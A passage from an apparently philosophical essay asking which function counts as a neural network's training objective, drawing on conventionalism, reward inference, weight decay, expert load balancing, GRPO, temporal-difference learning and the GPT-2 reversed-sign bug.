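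Copying Reichenbach's remedy and stipulating that everyone should use the ordinary metric does not always give the coded loss. It gives the coded loss L for program A. But program B codes L′, gives x a larger learning rate, and takes exactly the same steps, so the stipulation gives L for program B too. Which metric counts as ordinary also depends on the units somebody chose for recording the weights. Suppose a program stores u = x/2 instead of x. A change of a in x and b in y then has the ordinary squared length a²/4 + b² in u and y. The metric diag(1/4, 1) gives the same squared length in x and y.

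In *The Epistemology of Geometry* (1977), Clark Glymour objected to Reichenbach that the same observations can fit two theories without supporting them equally. He imagined a physicist who replaces Newton's force with the sum of two quantities, "gorce" and "morce", that nobody can measure separately. The observations support Newton's version better, because the rival adds something that they can't test. A flat surface with a universal force seems to have the same fault, but L′ with its metric doesn't. Each description of program A has one potential and one metric, and a change of units turns the unfamiliar metric into ordinary length. Glymour's objection is therefore a reason to distrust elaborate rivals, but not a reason to prefer L to L′.

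### Planners and rewards

Inferring what people want from what they do raises a similar problem, and its components are closer to those of training. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function and a planner. The reward function R gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner p turns any reward function into behaviour, and it includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, π, and looks for pairs (p, R) that satisfy p(R) = π.

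Suppose a woman drinks coffee every morning and tea every evening. She may have a reward function R that assigns 0.8 to coffee and 0.3 to tea in the morning, and −0.5 to coffee and 0.6 to tea in the evening, and always take the drink with the higher reward. A perfect minimizer of −R would behave the same way, since −0.8 is lower than −0.3. She might also have no preferences and follow a fixed habit. Or she might prefer tea at all hours but be too sleepy in the morning to walk past the coffee machine. A friend who wanted to bring her the morning drink she prefers would need to know which explanation is right.

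Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. Their one-line proof pairs the reward function with a planner that ignores it and always produces that behaviour. Watching a person for longer wouldn't help identify her reward function, because they already assume that the observer knows what she would do in every situation. They also use an earlier theorem about regret, which is the shortfall from the best total reward available. Whatever a helper does without knowing the reward function, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the worst possible.

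When several hypotheses fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this preference fails here, measuring the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that generates it. If the simplest pair that fits is the planner p and the reward R, a short extra piece of code can apply p to R to produce the policy π. Another short piece turns π into a trivial pair, such as the habit planner with a reward of zero everywhere, or a planner that maximizes immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else. The trivial pairs are therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair. Reversing the sign of both components also takes little code, so the explanation with −R is about as simple as the one with R.

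The claim that the intended pair is clearly *more* complex than the trivial ones is only a conjecture, supported by two arguments. The first is that a realistic planner has to specify the size of every bias, including why irrelevant numbers sway people's bids for chocolate more than their bids for wine. The second is that people disagree with each other, and with their earlier selves, about which choices are rational. The results also assume a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the intended pair has the shortest program.

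An optimizer turns a loss into updates much as a planner turns a reward into behaviour, so the same reasoning applies to training. A loss and an optimizer together can't be simpler than the bare update rule by more than a small margin, because a short program computes the update rule from them. For a program as small as A, that margin is bigger than the program itself, so the argument matters only for large programs. The conjecture carries over less well, because an engineer's loss and optimizer may each take a few lines, and neither contains a catalogue of human biases. Simplicity therefore needn't count against the coded loss, though it doesn't single it out either.

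The reversal of signs also threatens this case less than it seems to. Gradient descent on L is the same as gradient ascent on −L, and PyTorch's standard optimizers have a setting that switches between them. Nobody thinks that an engineer who uses the setting and reverses the sign of the loss has given training a new aim, because a low L counts as success either way. One could say the same of the woman with the coffee. The sign matters to Armstrong and Mindermann because they are concerned with a machine that infers a reward function and then maximises it on someone's behalf. If the machine inferred −R, it would do her as much harm as it could. L and L′ differ in more than sign, so the better comparison is with the woman who likes coffee in the morning and the woman who is merely sleepy.

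Armstrong and Mindermann are not conventionalists, since they write of the "true decomposition" of a person's behaviour. They conclude that finding it takes "normative assumptions" about what people value or what counts as roughly rational, which no observation can supply. They infer that people already share such assumptions, because people often agree about when someone else is being irrational. A conventionalist has to add that no fact makes these assumptions right or wrong. That is hard to believe about the woman, because she can be disappointed when a friend brings her tea, but it is easier to believe about a training run, where only the engineers can be disappointed.

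### GPT-3 outside its training data

People who agree on the loss and the optimizer can still disagree about the objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization* defines the base objective as the criterion by which training selects among possible networks. In an online discussion among people who work on AI safety, one participant asked what the base objective was for GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and what it would mean for the model to do worse by its own objective in use than in training. The second question makes sense only if the objective covers text outside the training data.

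The participant offered several candidates. The objective might be to predict the next word of any text, or of text assumed to be typical of the internet in 2019. It might also be to predict the next word of a random sample from the dataset OpenAI assembled, with OpenAI's sampling weights, or of a sample from only the passages the model saw. The last two differ more than they may seem to. According to OpenAI's paper on the model, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), training covered less than half of the largest collection of web text, while the model went through Wikipedia more than three times.

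All four candidates fit the same coded loss and the same run, but they score predictions on new text differently. Suppose an article from August 2024 mentions "the British prime minister", the next word is "Keir", and the model gives "Boris" a probability of 0.9 and "Keir" 0.001. That prediction is very poor for the actual text, with a loss of about 6.9, but excellent when judged as if the text dated from late 2019. If the objective covers only the dataset, the prediction has no score, because the article isn't in the dataset.

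One reply holds that the dataset is the correct choice and accepts that there is then no fact about what training signal the model received from text it never trained on. We can ask what signal it *would* have received, but that question is about a training run that didn't happen. The code supports this reply, since the program averaged the loss only over batches from the dataset. But anyone can also run the code's loss function on the 2024 article and get 6.9, and nothing in the function determines whether that number is a score on GPT-3's objective or just a number computed afterwards.

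Another respondent said this was the wrong question and preferred to ask for a "training story", an account of what sort of model the developers want and why they expect training to produce it. Developers of language models usually hope for something better than a pure predictor of text, so they may not need to know whether the model faithfully pursues prediction. The respondent still wanted to keep the older vocabulary for cases where developers intend the model to optimise a specified objective. Another participant came closer to conventionalism, and thought that GPT-3 obeys the objective of minimising its loss but also obeys objectives like "write coherent text", to the extent that someone can tell a useful story about how the training data leads to that behaviour.

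The questioner worried that vaguer language would let developers talk themselves into optimism, and proposed instead listing the reasonable candidate objectives and asking whether the model might fail by all of them. This is good advice for a conventionalist, because a conclusion that holds under every candidate doesn't depend on the convention. For example, the run is heading for a minimum at (0, 0) under both L and L′, but the point (1, 0) is worse than (0, 1.5) only under L, so anyone who asserts the second claim should give a reason for choosing L.

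### Whether source code is evidence

People wrote the training program and can read its code, whereas the surveyors can't look up the geometry of their surface and nobody can read a person's planner. If the code contains L, it seems perverse to call the choice of L a convention.

A formula's presence in the code does little to show that it is the training objective. An engineer could add a line to program A that computes L′ and prints it to a log, so that the file contains both functions. A reader can tell them apart by tracing which one the backward pass differentiates. This is a testable claim about how the program works. Deleting the line for L′ would leave the trained weights unchanged, while deleting the line for L would stop the training.

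Reading the files also distinguishes program A from program B, which no record of their weights can do. Suppose someone replaces the loss in each with K = ½(x + y − 1)². At (1, 1) the gradient of K is (1, 1). Program A, which has a learning rate of 0.1 for both x and y, moves to (0.9, 0.9), while program B, which has a learning rate of 0.4 for x and 0.1 for y, moves to (0.6, 0.9). Someone who had read both files could predict this, and anyone could check it by running the edited programs. Reichenbach's universal forces allow no such experiment, because the surveyors would get the same measurements on the curved surface as on the flat one. The parallel with geometry therefore fails on this point, and source code is evidence about the process.

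A conventionalist can accept all this and still describe program A by L′ and the metric diag(1/4, 1), as long as they treat the edit as changing both. But they had to read the file to know that the metric would change. Someone who had only L′ and its metric and was told to swap in a new potential would have predicted (0.6, 0.9). So the description with L contains information about the program that the description with L′ lacks.

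Anyone who reads the code can tell which function an engineer can replace, but people still have to choose whether to reserve the word "objective" for that function. Reading the code more closely won't settle that choice, because it depends on what they want to do with the program, as does the question of when two algorithms are the same.

### A learner without source code

The brain learns without any training code that we could read. The spike-timing rule that Dexheimer and colleagues studied descends two functions that rank outcomes differently, and its formula contains neither. If reading the code were the only way to favour one function over another, every claim about the brain's objective would be a convention.

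Neuroscientists can, however, do something like editing. If a rat has already learned that a tone predicts sugar water, and the sugar then follows a tone and a light together, the rat learns little about the light. The usual explanation is that learning depends on the prediction error δ, the reward received minus the reward expected, and that the tone has already brought δ to zero. In *A causal link between prediction errors, dopamine neurons and learning*, Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013) activated rats' dopamine neurons, using light delivered into the brain, at the moment the expected sugar arrived. These rats did learn about the extra cue. The experimenters had in effect replaced a zero error with a positive one, and the rest of the rats' learning system responded to it.

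So a scientist without source code can still find out that a particular signal drives learning, and this finding is no more a convention than the result of editing program A, but the experiment doesn't reveal a loss. Suppose an animal keeps separate estimates for two cues and changes each in proportion to its own error. These updates descend half the sum of the squared errors under the ordinary metric. Wherever neither error is zero, they also descend the sum of the errors' absolute sizes, under a metric that divides the squared length of each change by the size of the corresponding error. The two functions can rank the same errors differently. Errors of 1 and 1 score lower than errors of 1.5 and 0.1 on the squared version (1 against 1.13), but higher on the absolute version (2 against 1.6). Artificially changing an error alters the updates in the same way under both descriptions.

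Evolution might give a reason to choose the squared error over the absolute error, if one large mistake had harmed the animal's ancestors more than two moderate ones. That would be a fact about which errors mattered for survival, much like an engineer's habit of keeping the runs with the lowest printed loss. It would not show that anything in the brain computes a squared error. To show that, somebody would have to find a component whose replacement makes the same synapses, following the same rule, descend a different function. Brains may have no such component, in which case a neuroscientist who writes down the squared error and one who writes down the absolute error are not making competing claims about the mechanism.

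## Does training code contain one loss whose gradient drives the update?

Programs A and B each compute a single loss, and only the gradient of that loss moves their weights. The implementation argument depends on real training code working the same way, so that a reader can find one function to call the objective. Much real code works differently. Part of what the engineers want may be outside the loss, or the program may differentiate a number that nobody wants to lower. Some common updates aren't the gradient of any function.

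### Weight decay in the loss or in the optimizer

Engineers often want a network to fit its data with small weights. They can add a penalty on large weights to the loss, which is called L2 regularization, or they can leave the loss unchanged and have the optimizer shrink every weight a little at each step, which is weight decay in the strict sense.

Suppose a weight is 2, the gradient of the error is 1, and the learning rate and the weight decay coefficient are both 0.1. If the loss includes the penalty 0.05w², the penalty adds 0.2 to the gradient, and a step of SGD takes the weight to 2 − 0.1 × 1.2 = 1.88. If the optimizer applies the decay instead, it subtracts 0.1 × 1 for the error and 0.1 × 0.1 × 2 for the decay, and the weight is again 1.88. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, prove that the two methods always take the same steps under plain SGD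 if the penalty is scaled to match the learning rate. According to *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025), this is no longer true when SGD uses momentum, a running average of past gradients.

The equivalence between a penalty in the loss and weight decay in the optimizer also fails for Adam. On its first step, Adam in effect divides the gradient by its own size, so it moves the weight by 0.1 whether the gradient is 1 or 1.2. With the penalty in the loss, the weight goes from 2 to 1.90, the same as with no penalty. With the decay in the optimizer, it goes to 1.88. Loshchilov and Hutter named the second version AdamW and found that it reduced test error on images by 15% in relative terms. They also noted that popular software libraries had been adding the penalty to the loss while calling it weight decay. Language models now commonly use AdamW, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic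 AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as a typical decay.

Under SGD this looks like programs A and B again, since two programs take the same steps with different coded losses. But this case is a bigger problem for the implementation argument. Let the error be ½(w − 1)², whose gradient at w = 2 is indeed 1. The error is lowest at w = 1, but a program with the decay in its optimizer moves from there to 0.99 and eventually settles near 0.91, and every step below 1 raises the error. The program's coded loss therefore isn't even one of the potentials consistent with its updates.

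With SGD, the defender can add the missing penalty and call ½(w − 1)² + 0.05w² the objective, but AdamW has no single penalty to add. Loshchilov and Hutter show that if an optimizer divides each weight's gradient by a fixed number, weight decay is equivalent to a penalty on each squared weight in proportion to that number. Adam instead divides by a number that changes with the recent size of the weight's gradients. If that size rises from 1 to 4, the matching penalty rises from 0.05w² to 0.2w², so the function that AdamW descends changes during training.

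### Balancing experts with and without a loss

Many large language models are mixtures of experts. Some of their layers consist of many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token (a word or word fragment) to a few of them. If nothing prevents it, the router may send most tokens to the same few experts. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) describes how the rarely used experts then receive too little gradient to learn much, while the busy ones become bottlenecks.

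The standard remedy for unbalanced experts is an extra term in the loss. For n experts, the term is nΣfᵢPᵢ, where fᵢ is the share of tokens that expert i receives and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives it. With two experts, shares of 0.75 and 0.25 and probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 give 1.2, while an even split gives 1. The program multiplies this term by a coefficient and adds it to the main loss. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) explains that a small coefficient leaves the experts unbalanced and a large one makes the model worse.

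That paper's alternative balances the load on experts without adding a term to the loss. Each expert has a bias, which the program adds to the router's score for that expert when selecting experts. After each batch, the program lowers the bias of every overloaded expert by a fixed amount and raises the bias of every underloaded one by the same amount. Suppose a token's scores for two experts are 0.60 and 0.58, and the fixed amount is 0.001. If the first expert is overloaded and the second underloaded for eleven batches in a row, the scores become 0.589 and 0.591, and the token goes to the second expert. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) stresses that the bias affects only which experts the program selects, not how much each selected expert counts in the output.

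DeepSeek-V3, a 2024 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, balances its experts mainly in this way. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the model also keeps a very weak balancing loss to prevent extreme imbalance within a single sequence of text, though people sometimes conclude that it has none. The model's successor has the same combination, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

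Other recent models also combine the two, but change the bias rule. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) argues that a bias which always moves by the same amount can never settle on the right value, so Trinity Large makes smaller changes when the imbalance is smaller, and adds momentum. The model in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) starts with bias changes of 0.001 and reduces them after a warm-up. Its loss includes a sequence-balancing term with a coefficient of 0.0005 and a term with a coefficient of 0.00001 that keeps the router's scores from growing too large. But the *Sigma-MoE-Tiny Technical Report* (2025) reports that, with 96 experts and one expert per token, biases balanced the load much worse than the conventional loss alone, giving the busiest expert almost half of all tokens and the least busy none.

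In effect, these programs contain a second optimizer, with its own step size and sometimes its own momentum, but the code defines no loss for it to minimize, so theorists have supplied one. *Grove MoE* (2025) describes the bias rule as a form of gradient descent on the imbalance. *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) constructs a bowl-shaped function of the biases whose gradient is, on average, each expert's load minus an equal share. Such a loss is a theory of the program in the philosopher Raymond Turner's sense, like the exponential loss that statisticians found for AdaBoost.

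Calling balance a matter of using the hardware well doesn't exclude it from the objective if the coded loss is the objective, because some models balance with a term in that loss. The same aim is then part of the objective in those models but not in models that balance with biases. One reason to accept this is that the choice affects the trained network. *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control* (2026) trained models both ways and then set the biases to zero. On text from a single domain, the biases had removed about half of the information carried by the choice of experts, and setting them to zero restored more than half of what was lost. The harm from a balancing loss is entirely in the weights, so it can't be switched off. Where an aim appears in the code can therefore matter a great deal, but the coded loss is only one of the places to look for what the engineers built the program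 to do.

### Scaled losses

The number that a training program differentiates is sometimes a multiple of the loss its engineers monitor. To save memory and time, many programs do part of their arithmetic in a 16-bit format whose smallest positive number is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so a gradient of 2 × 10⁻⁸ would round to zero. The usual remedy is loss scaling. The program multiplies the loss by, say, 1,024 before the backward pass, which makes every gradient 1,024 times larger, then divides the gradients by 1,024 in a more precise format before the optimizer uses them.

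Programs often adjust the factor during a run, lowering it when a gradient becomes too large to represent and raising it otherwise. If the loss falls from 2.0 to 1.9 while the factor doubles from 1,024 to 2,048, the number that the program differentiates rises from 2,048 to about 3,891. On a strict reading of the implementation argument, the objective has changed and the model has got worse at it. This is easy to fix, because multiplying a loss by a positive constant doesn't change how it ranks networks. But the argument's defender then has to look at what the program does with the gradient afterwards, and can't just take the number on which it calls the backward pass as the objective.

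### Losses that do not measure success

Policy-gradient methods, a family of reinforcement learning algorithms that includes REINFORCE, are a harder case. A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its actions, usually a set of probabilities, and engineers want it to collect as much reward as possible on average. The program can't differentiate the average reward directly, because the reward comes from outside the network. Instead, it tries some actions, multiplies the logarithm of each action's probability by the reward that followed, and averages the results. The negative of this average is named "loss" in the code.

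Suppose a system chooses action A with probability p and action B otherwise. A earns a reward of 2 and B earns 1, so the average reward is 1 + p. The system starts at p = ½ and happens to try each action once. The loss is

−½(2 ln p + ln(1 − p))

and its derivative at p = ½ is −1, exactly the negative of the derivative of the average reward. A small step therefore improves the policy. Elsewhere the two functions part company. The loss is lowest at p = ⅔, whereas the average reward is highest when the system always chooses A. At p = 0.9 the average reward has risen from 1.5 to 1.9, but the loss on this batch has also risen, from about 1.04 to 1.26.

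OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter on policy optimization in its Spinning Up course, warns students that the loss in this kind of training differs from an ordinary loss. An ordinary loss uses data that don't depend on the weights, but here the current policy generates the data, so the program has to collect new data after each update. The loss also doesn't approximate the average reward, even in expectation. Students who keep minimising it on one batch will usually see performance collapse. The course says the loss "means nothing" and tells students to watch the average return instead.

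The update here also comes before the loss, which is the reverse of the order assumed in the implementation argument. Researchers first derived the update that would raise the average reward. Stanford's *Policy Gradients* advises programmers to write a "surrogate loss" whose gradient equals that update, because differentiation software needs a scalar to work on.

GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a method that many developers use to train language models to reason, is the most extreme example. The model writes several replies to one question and the program scores them. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) gives the formula. To get each reply's advantage, the program subtracts the group's average reward from the reply's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It then multiplies the advantage by the ratio of the reply's probability under the current weights to its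 probability under the weights that generated it. The program limits the effect of ratios far from 1, averages over the group, and may subtract a KL term, which penalises the model for drifting from a reference model.

Take two equally long replies, one right and one wrong, with rewards of 1 and 0. The average is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation, which makes the advantages +1 and −1. On the first update after the model writes them, both ratios are 1, so the loss is −½(1 − 1) = 0. Now suppose that raising some weight by one unit would raise the log probability of the right reply by 0.5 and lower that of the wrong reply by 0.5. The derivative of the loss for that weight is −½(0.5 + 0.5) = −0.5, so the program raises the weight and makes the right reply more likely. The loss would have been 0 whichever reply was right. (If the replies had 10 and 30 tokens and the program averaged over tokens,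 the loss would be 0.5 or −0.5, which says no more about how good the replies were.)

This has puzzled people who run the method. In the forum thread *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*, a user asks whether a model is learning at all. A reply points out that the gradients in the user's log are not zero, and that the final loss, about 0.00002, is almost exactly the KL term. Hugging Face's widely used GRPO trainer now leaves out the KL term by default, according to its *TRL documentation*.

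GRPO doesn't quite maximize the average reward either, though that seems the obvious objective if the coded loss isn't the one. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, study the case in which every reply is simply right or wrong. Let p be the probability that the model answers a question correctly. On average, REINFORCE updates follow the gradient of the mean of p over all questions. With large groups, GRPO updates follow the gradient of the mean of something close to 2 arcsin √p. The difference arises because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Designers usually justify such adjustments as a way to make the updates less noisy.

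These functions can rank models differently. A model that answers each of two questions correctly 80% of the time has a mean p of 0.8, while one that answers them correctly 99% and 60% of the time has a mean p of 0.795. The arcsine function gives the second model the higher score, about 2.36 to 2.21. The function being maximized also depends on the number of replies per question. With only two, and ignoring a small constant that prevents division by zero, the formula that Davis and Recht derive reduces to p. An engineer who asks for 64 replies instead of two therefore changes the function without editing the loss. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer the arcsine to p, and they note that a flexible enough model would maximize both by answering every question correctly.

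### Differentiating only part of the calculation

A stop-gradient operation marks a number as a constant, so that the backward pass ignores how it depends on the weights. *Why Does GRPO Loss Start at Zero and Grow During OpenR1 Training?* (besthub.dev) reproduces code from a GRPO trainer that uses this operation. When the current weights generated the replies, the trainer computes the ratio by taking the log probability ℓ, subtracting a copy of ℓ marked as constant, and exponentiating the result. The ratio is therefore e⁰ = 1 whatever the weights are. But the differentiation software treats only the copy as fixed, so it computes the derivative of ℓ and the weights change.

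If the replies are held fixed, the number this program computes doesn't change with the weights, so its true gradient is zero everywhere. The gradient that drives training is the gradient of a different function, in which the copy keeps its current value while the weights vary. The first premise of the implementation argument is that the program explicitly represents one loss function, and here it isn't clear which function that is.

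BYOL and SimSiam, two methods from 2020 for learning about images without labels, use stop-gradients. Both alter a picture in two ways, for instance by cropping it or changing its colours, and train a network to give similar outputs for the two versions. The easiest way to do this is to give the same output for every picture, which is useless. SimSiam compares one output with the other, which it treats as a constant. BYOL takes the second output from another network, which receives no gradient and whose weights are a slow-moving average of the first network's.

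A network with one weight, w, illustrates the effect. Let the two versions of a picture be the numbers 1 and 2, so that the outputs are w and 2w, and let the loss be half the squared difference, ½(w − 2w)² = ½w². Differentiating through both outputs gives w. From w = 1, a step of 0.1 leads to 0.9, and further steps lead towards 0, where the network outputs 0 for every picture. If the second output is marked as constant, the derivative is (w − 2w) × 1 = −w, and the same step leads to 1.1, which raises the loss from 0.5 to 0.605. With further steps, the weight would grow forever. SimSiam prevents this by comparing only the directions of its outputs, and it also passes one of them through a small extra network.

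Xinlei Chen and Kaiming He, who designed SimSiam, tried removing the stop-gradient. The loss soon reached its lowest possible value, but the network learned nothing useful. If the objective is the loss function written in the code, the version without the stop-gradient minimized it much better.

One can instead describe each step as descending a function in which the marked part is held constant. For the toy network, this function is ½(w − 2)² at the first step and ½(w − 2.2)² at the second. This accurately describes what the software differentiates, but training then has a new objective at every step. The expert-balancing term nΣfᵢPᵢ has to be described the same way, although it contains no stop-gradient. The shares fᵢ come from counting tokens, and a tiny change in the weights almost never changes a count, so the gradient passes only through the probabilities Pᵢ.

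### Updates that are no function's gradient

A series of frozen functions may or may not fit together into a single function. One test uses the Jacobian of the average update, which is the table of how fast each component of the update changes with each weight. If the update is the gradient of some smooth function, or the negative of that gradient, the entry for component i and weight j must equal the entry for component j and weight i, because both are the same second derivative taken in a different order. So if the Jacobian isn't symmetric, no such function exists. The same fact showed earlier that no potential with the metric diag(1/4, 1) fits program A once an engineer has retargeted it to K.

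Temporal-difference learning fails this test, as Etienne Barnard showed in 1993. The method moves each estimate of future reward towards the reward received plus the next estimate, which it treats as constant. Suppose a mouse hears a bell, then sees a light, then gets cheese worth 1. On other occasions the light comes on without the bell, so that there are two lights for every bell. If b and l are the estimates for the bell and the light, and later rewards count in full, the average update is proportional to

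(l − b, 2(1 − l))

The first component changes by 1 per unit of l, while the second doesn't change with b, so no function has the two components as its partial derivatives.

*Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024) writes out the Jacobian for neural networks and traces the asymmetry to one term, which multiplies the gradient of the next estimate by the gradient of the present one. The order of multiplication matters in that term, while the other terms are symmetric. *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting* (2020) adds that for simple linear estimates the update is an exact gradient if the sequence of situations is reversible, meaning that it is statistically the same when run backwards. The mouse's world isn't reversible, because the bell always comes before the light.

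It's tempting to conclude that temporal-difference learning has no potential. The test shows only that it has none under the ordinary metric. Under another metric, the Riemannian gradient need not have a symmetric Jacobian. Write x for b − 1 and y for l − 1, the errors in the two estimates. The mouse's average update is then (y − x, −2y). Now take the function

½(x² + 2xy + 3y²)

whose partial derivatives are x + y and x + 3y, and the metric with rows (1, 1) and (1, 2). Multiplying this metric by the negative of the update, (x − y, 2y), gives (x + y, x + 3y). So the mouse's learning is steepest descent on that function after all, even at the point where both errors are zero.

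This is expected from the theorem of Shoji and colleagues, which requires only that some function keeps falling. An update that leads back to where it started has no potential under any metric, because a function can't keep falling all the way around a loop. The flow x′ = −y, y′ = x moves in circles, and it is the simplest model of two networks that train against each other, with one lowering the product xy and the other raising it.

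The usual policy-gradient update can also fail the Jacobian test. Engineers often discount later rewards, so with a discount of 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 0.35 of its full value. The correct gradient of the discounted total applies the discount twice, once to the rewards that follow a decision and again to decisions that come late in the episode. Most programs leave out the second discount. In *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, Nota and Thomas (2019) asked whether the resulting update is the gradient of some other objective.

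An example with two decisions shows that the update need not be the gradient of any loss. The system continues with probability p or else stops. If it continues, it makes a second choice, which earns a reward of 1 with probability q. Each probability depends on its own weight. When both are ½, the usual update with a discount of 0.9 is (0.1125, 0.125). The first component changes by 0.05625 per unit of the second weight, while the second changes by 0.0625 per unit of the first. These rates would have to be equal if the update were a gradient, so it is not the gradient of any function. Without discounting, the rates are equal and the update is the gradient of pq, the probability of a reward.

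The same example shows that the failure can be minor. The update's first component is always 0.9 times the derivative of pq with respect to the first weight, and its second component is exactly the derivative with respect to the second. The update is therefore steepest ascent on pq with a learning rate 10% lower for the first weight, which is equivalent to steepest ascent under the metric diag(1/0.9, 1). Nota and Thomas themselves caution that an update can increase an objective without being its ordinary gradient.

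The paper's other main example is more alarming. One weight sets the probability p of choosing the first action in every situation. That action earns 1 instead of −1 at the first decision. At the second decision it earns −2 instead of 2, but leads to a reward of 100 instead of −100. The program discounts future rewards completely, so it counts only the immediate reward at each decision, and the −2 outweighs the 1. The update therefore keeps lowering p, towards the worst possible total of −99. It also drives the fully discounted objective, which counts only the first reward, to its worst value. The update passes the Jacobian test because there is only one weight. It is the gradient of −2p, which nobody would choose as an objective for this task.

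Nota and Thomas also checked eight popular algorithms and the papers that introduced them. All eight algorithms leave out the second use of the discount, and only one paper mentions it. In a 2026 revision, they count two papers that make plainly false claims about which gradient their update follows. They add that their theorem doesn't apply to the surrogate losses that some of these algorithms use within a single batch. There the data are fixed, and the update follows the gradient of a function defined in the program, though that function changes with the next batch.

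### The function from which the code was derived

The best fix is to define the objective as the function from which the designers derived the code. With loss scaling, the objective is then the unscaled loss, because the engineers started from it. For REINFORCE, the objective is the average reward, even though the program never computes it, and the "loss" in the code is a tool for obtaining its gradient. GRPO has the same objective if its designers divided by the standard deviation only to stabilize the updates, regardless of what Davis and Recht later found.

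Temporal-difference learning is a less clear case. *Stochastic Approximation with Markov Noise* (2020) presents it as approximate gradient descent on the mean squared error of the predictions. The true values are unknown, so the program uses its own next estimate instead. On this account the objective is the squared error. The method may not reach the lowest error its estimates allow, but Nota and Thomas cite a proof that for linear estimates, under standard conditions, its final error is within a fixed multiple of that minimum. Researchers later designed methods to improve on temporal-difference learning that do follow the gradient of a stated error. If those methods count as having an objective, it seems harsh to say that temporal-difference learning has none.

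In other cases there may be no suitable function to find. The bias rule for experts began as an instruction to lower the bias of whichever expert is overloaded, and the function that explains it came later. Loshchilov and Hutter took their version of weight decay from a 1988 rule that shrinks the weights directly, not from a penalty. SimSiam's designers began with a function, the similarity of two outputs, but they use the stop-gradient to keep the network from maximising it in the easiest way.

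The implementation argument was attractive because anyone could settle the question by reading the program, and the repair also gives that up. Davis and Recht give a recipe for deriving the weights on replies from a function of p. One engineer might divide by the standard deviation to make the updates less noisy, while another uses the recipe to maximize the function whose gradient GRPO turns out to follow, and both could write the same file. According to the repair, the first program's objective is the average reward and the second's is a function close to the arcsine. Only the engineers' notes or memories could show which is which, so the implementation argument now depends on design history even when the source code is complete and runs as written.

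## What was the objective when the code and the intention disagreed?

The two defences of the coded loss give the same answer unless a bug makes the training program follow a different function from the one its engineers intended. Engineers have described several such bugs in enough detail for us to ask what the objective was while each one lasted.

### A reversed sign

In 2019, researchers at OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a cheerful tone. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, describe the method. Paid labellers saw four continuations of a passage and picked the most positive and happy one. A second network, the reward model, learned from these choices to give any continuation a score r. Reinforcement learning then adjusted GPT-2 to maximise the average of

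R = r − β log(π/ρ)

where π is the probability that the current model gives the continuation and ρ is the probability that the original model gave it. The second term, the KL penalty, keeps the text fluent by lowering the reward for continuations that the original model would hardly ever write. In a test without it, the model produced strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly".

Then someone reorganised the code and reversed the sign of the reward by mistake. Ziegler and colleagues write that this would usually have produced incoherent text, but that the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. They don't show the faulty line. Their account makes sense if one reversal applied to the whole of R and the other only to the penalty inside it, which would have restored the penalty's original sign. The following table uses invented scores for three continuations, with β =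 0.1.

| Continuation | r | log(π/ρ) | R as intended | All of R reversed | Only r reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 2 | 5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| Sexually explicit | −3 | 5 | −3.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Gibberish | −1 | 60 | −7 | 7 | −5 |

If the bug had reversed all of R, gibberish would have scored highest. Because it reversed only r, the explicit text did. The researchers had told labellers to treat such text as strongly negative and never to choose it. The reward model had learned this well, so GPT-2 soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and found out only when it had finished. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a post about the project, suggests that something like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the assembly line, could have prevented this.

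If the implementation argument is right, the objective during that run was −r − β log(π/ρ), because the program computed this reward and trained the model to increase it. The bug was an accidental case of retargeting, and training optimized the new function efficiently. Anyone who had read the code carefully beforehand could have predicted the result, while someone who knew only what the team intended would have predicted cheerful stories.

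But for policy-gradient methods, the repaired argument identifies the objective as the function from which the designers derived the code, which here is R. It therefore leads to the same conclusion as the intention view, in the sort of case where the two should differ. A defender can avoid this by appealing to the reward in the code instead of the loss. But then it is hard to explain why the designers' intentions should override the code for the loss and not for the reward.

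On the intention view, R was the objective all along and the run failed at it. This explains why everyone calls the episode a bug and why the team corrected the sign. But R describes only what the run was supposed to do. The run started at the original model, where the penalty is zero, and ended with much lower scores and a positive penalty, so the average of R fell. No choice of metric can therefore make R describe what the run did. So an advocate of the update view, or a conventionalist, can rule out R from the path alone, which wasn't possible with L and L′.

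The update view explains the outcome less well. Each update made a continuation less likely if its score was high and more likely if its score was low, but that doesn't explain why the model ended up writing explicit text rather than, say, sad text. We need the scores, and the instructions to the labellers behind them, to explain that.

Summarising models in the same project also failed by learning to copy whole sentences, because labellers preferred copies more than the researchers did. This was not a bug, since the program optimised the reward the researchers had given it. The fault lay in how they had obtained that reward.

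### An average of averages

The sign error lasted one night, but many programs averaged their loss incorrectly for years. Few people noticed because training seemed to work.

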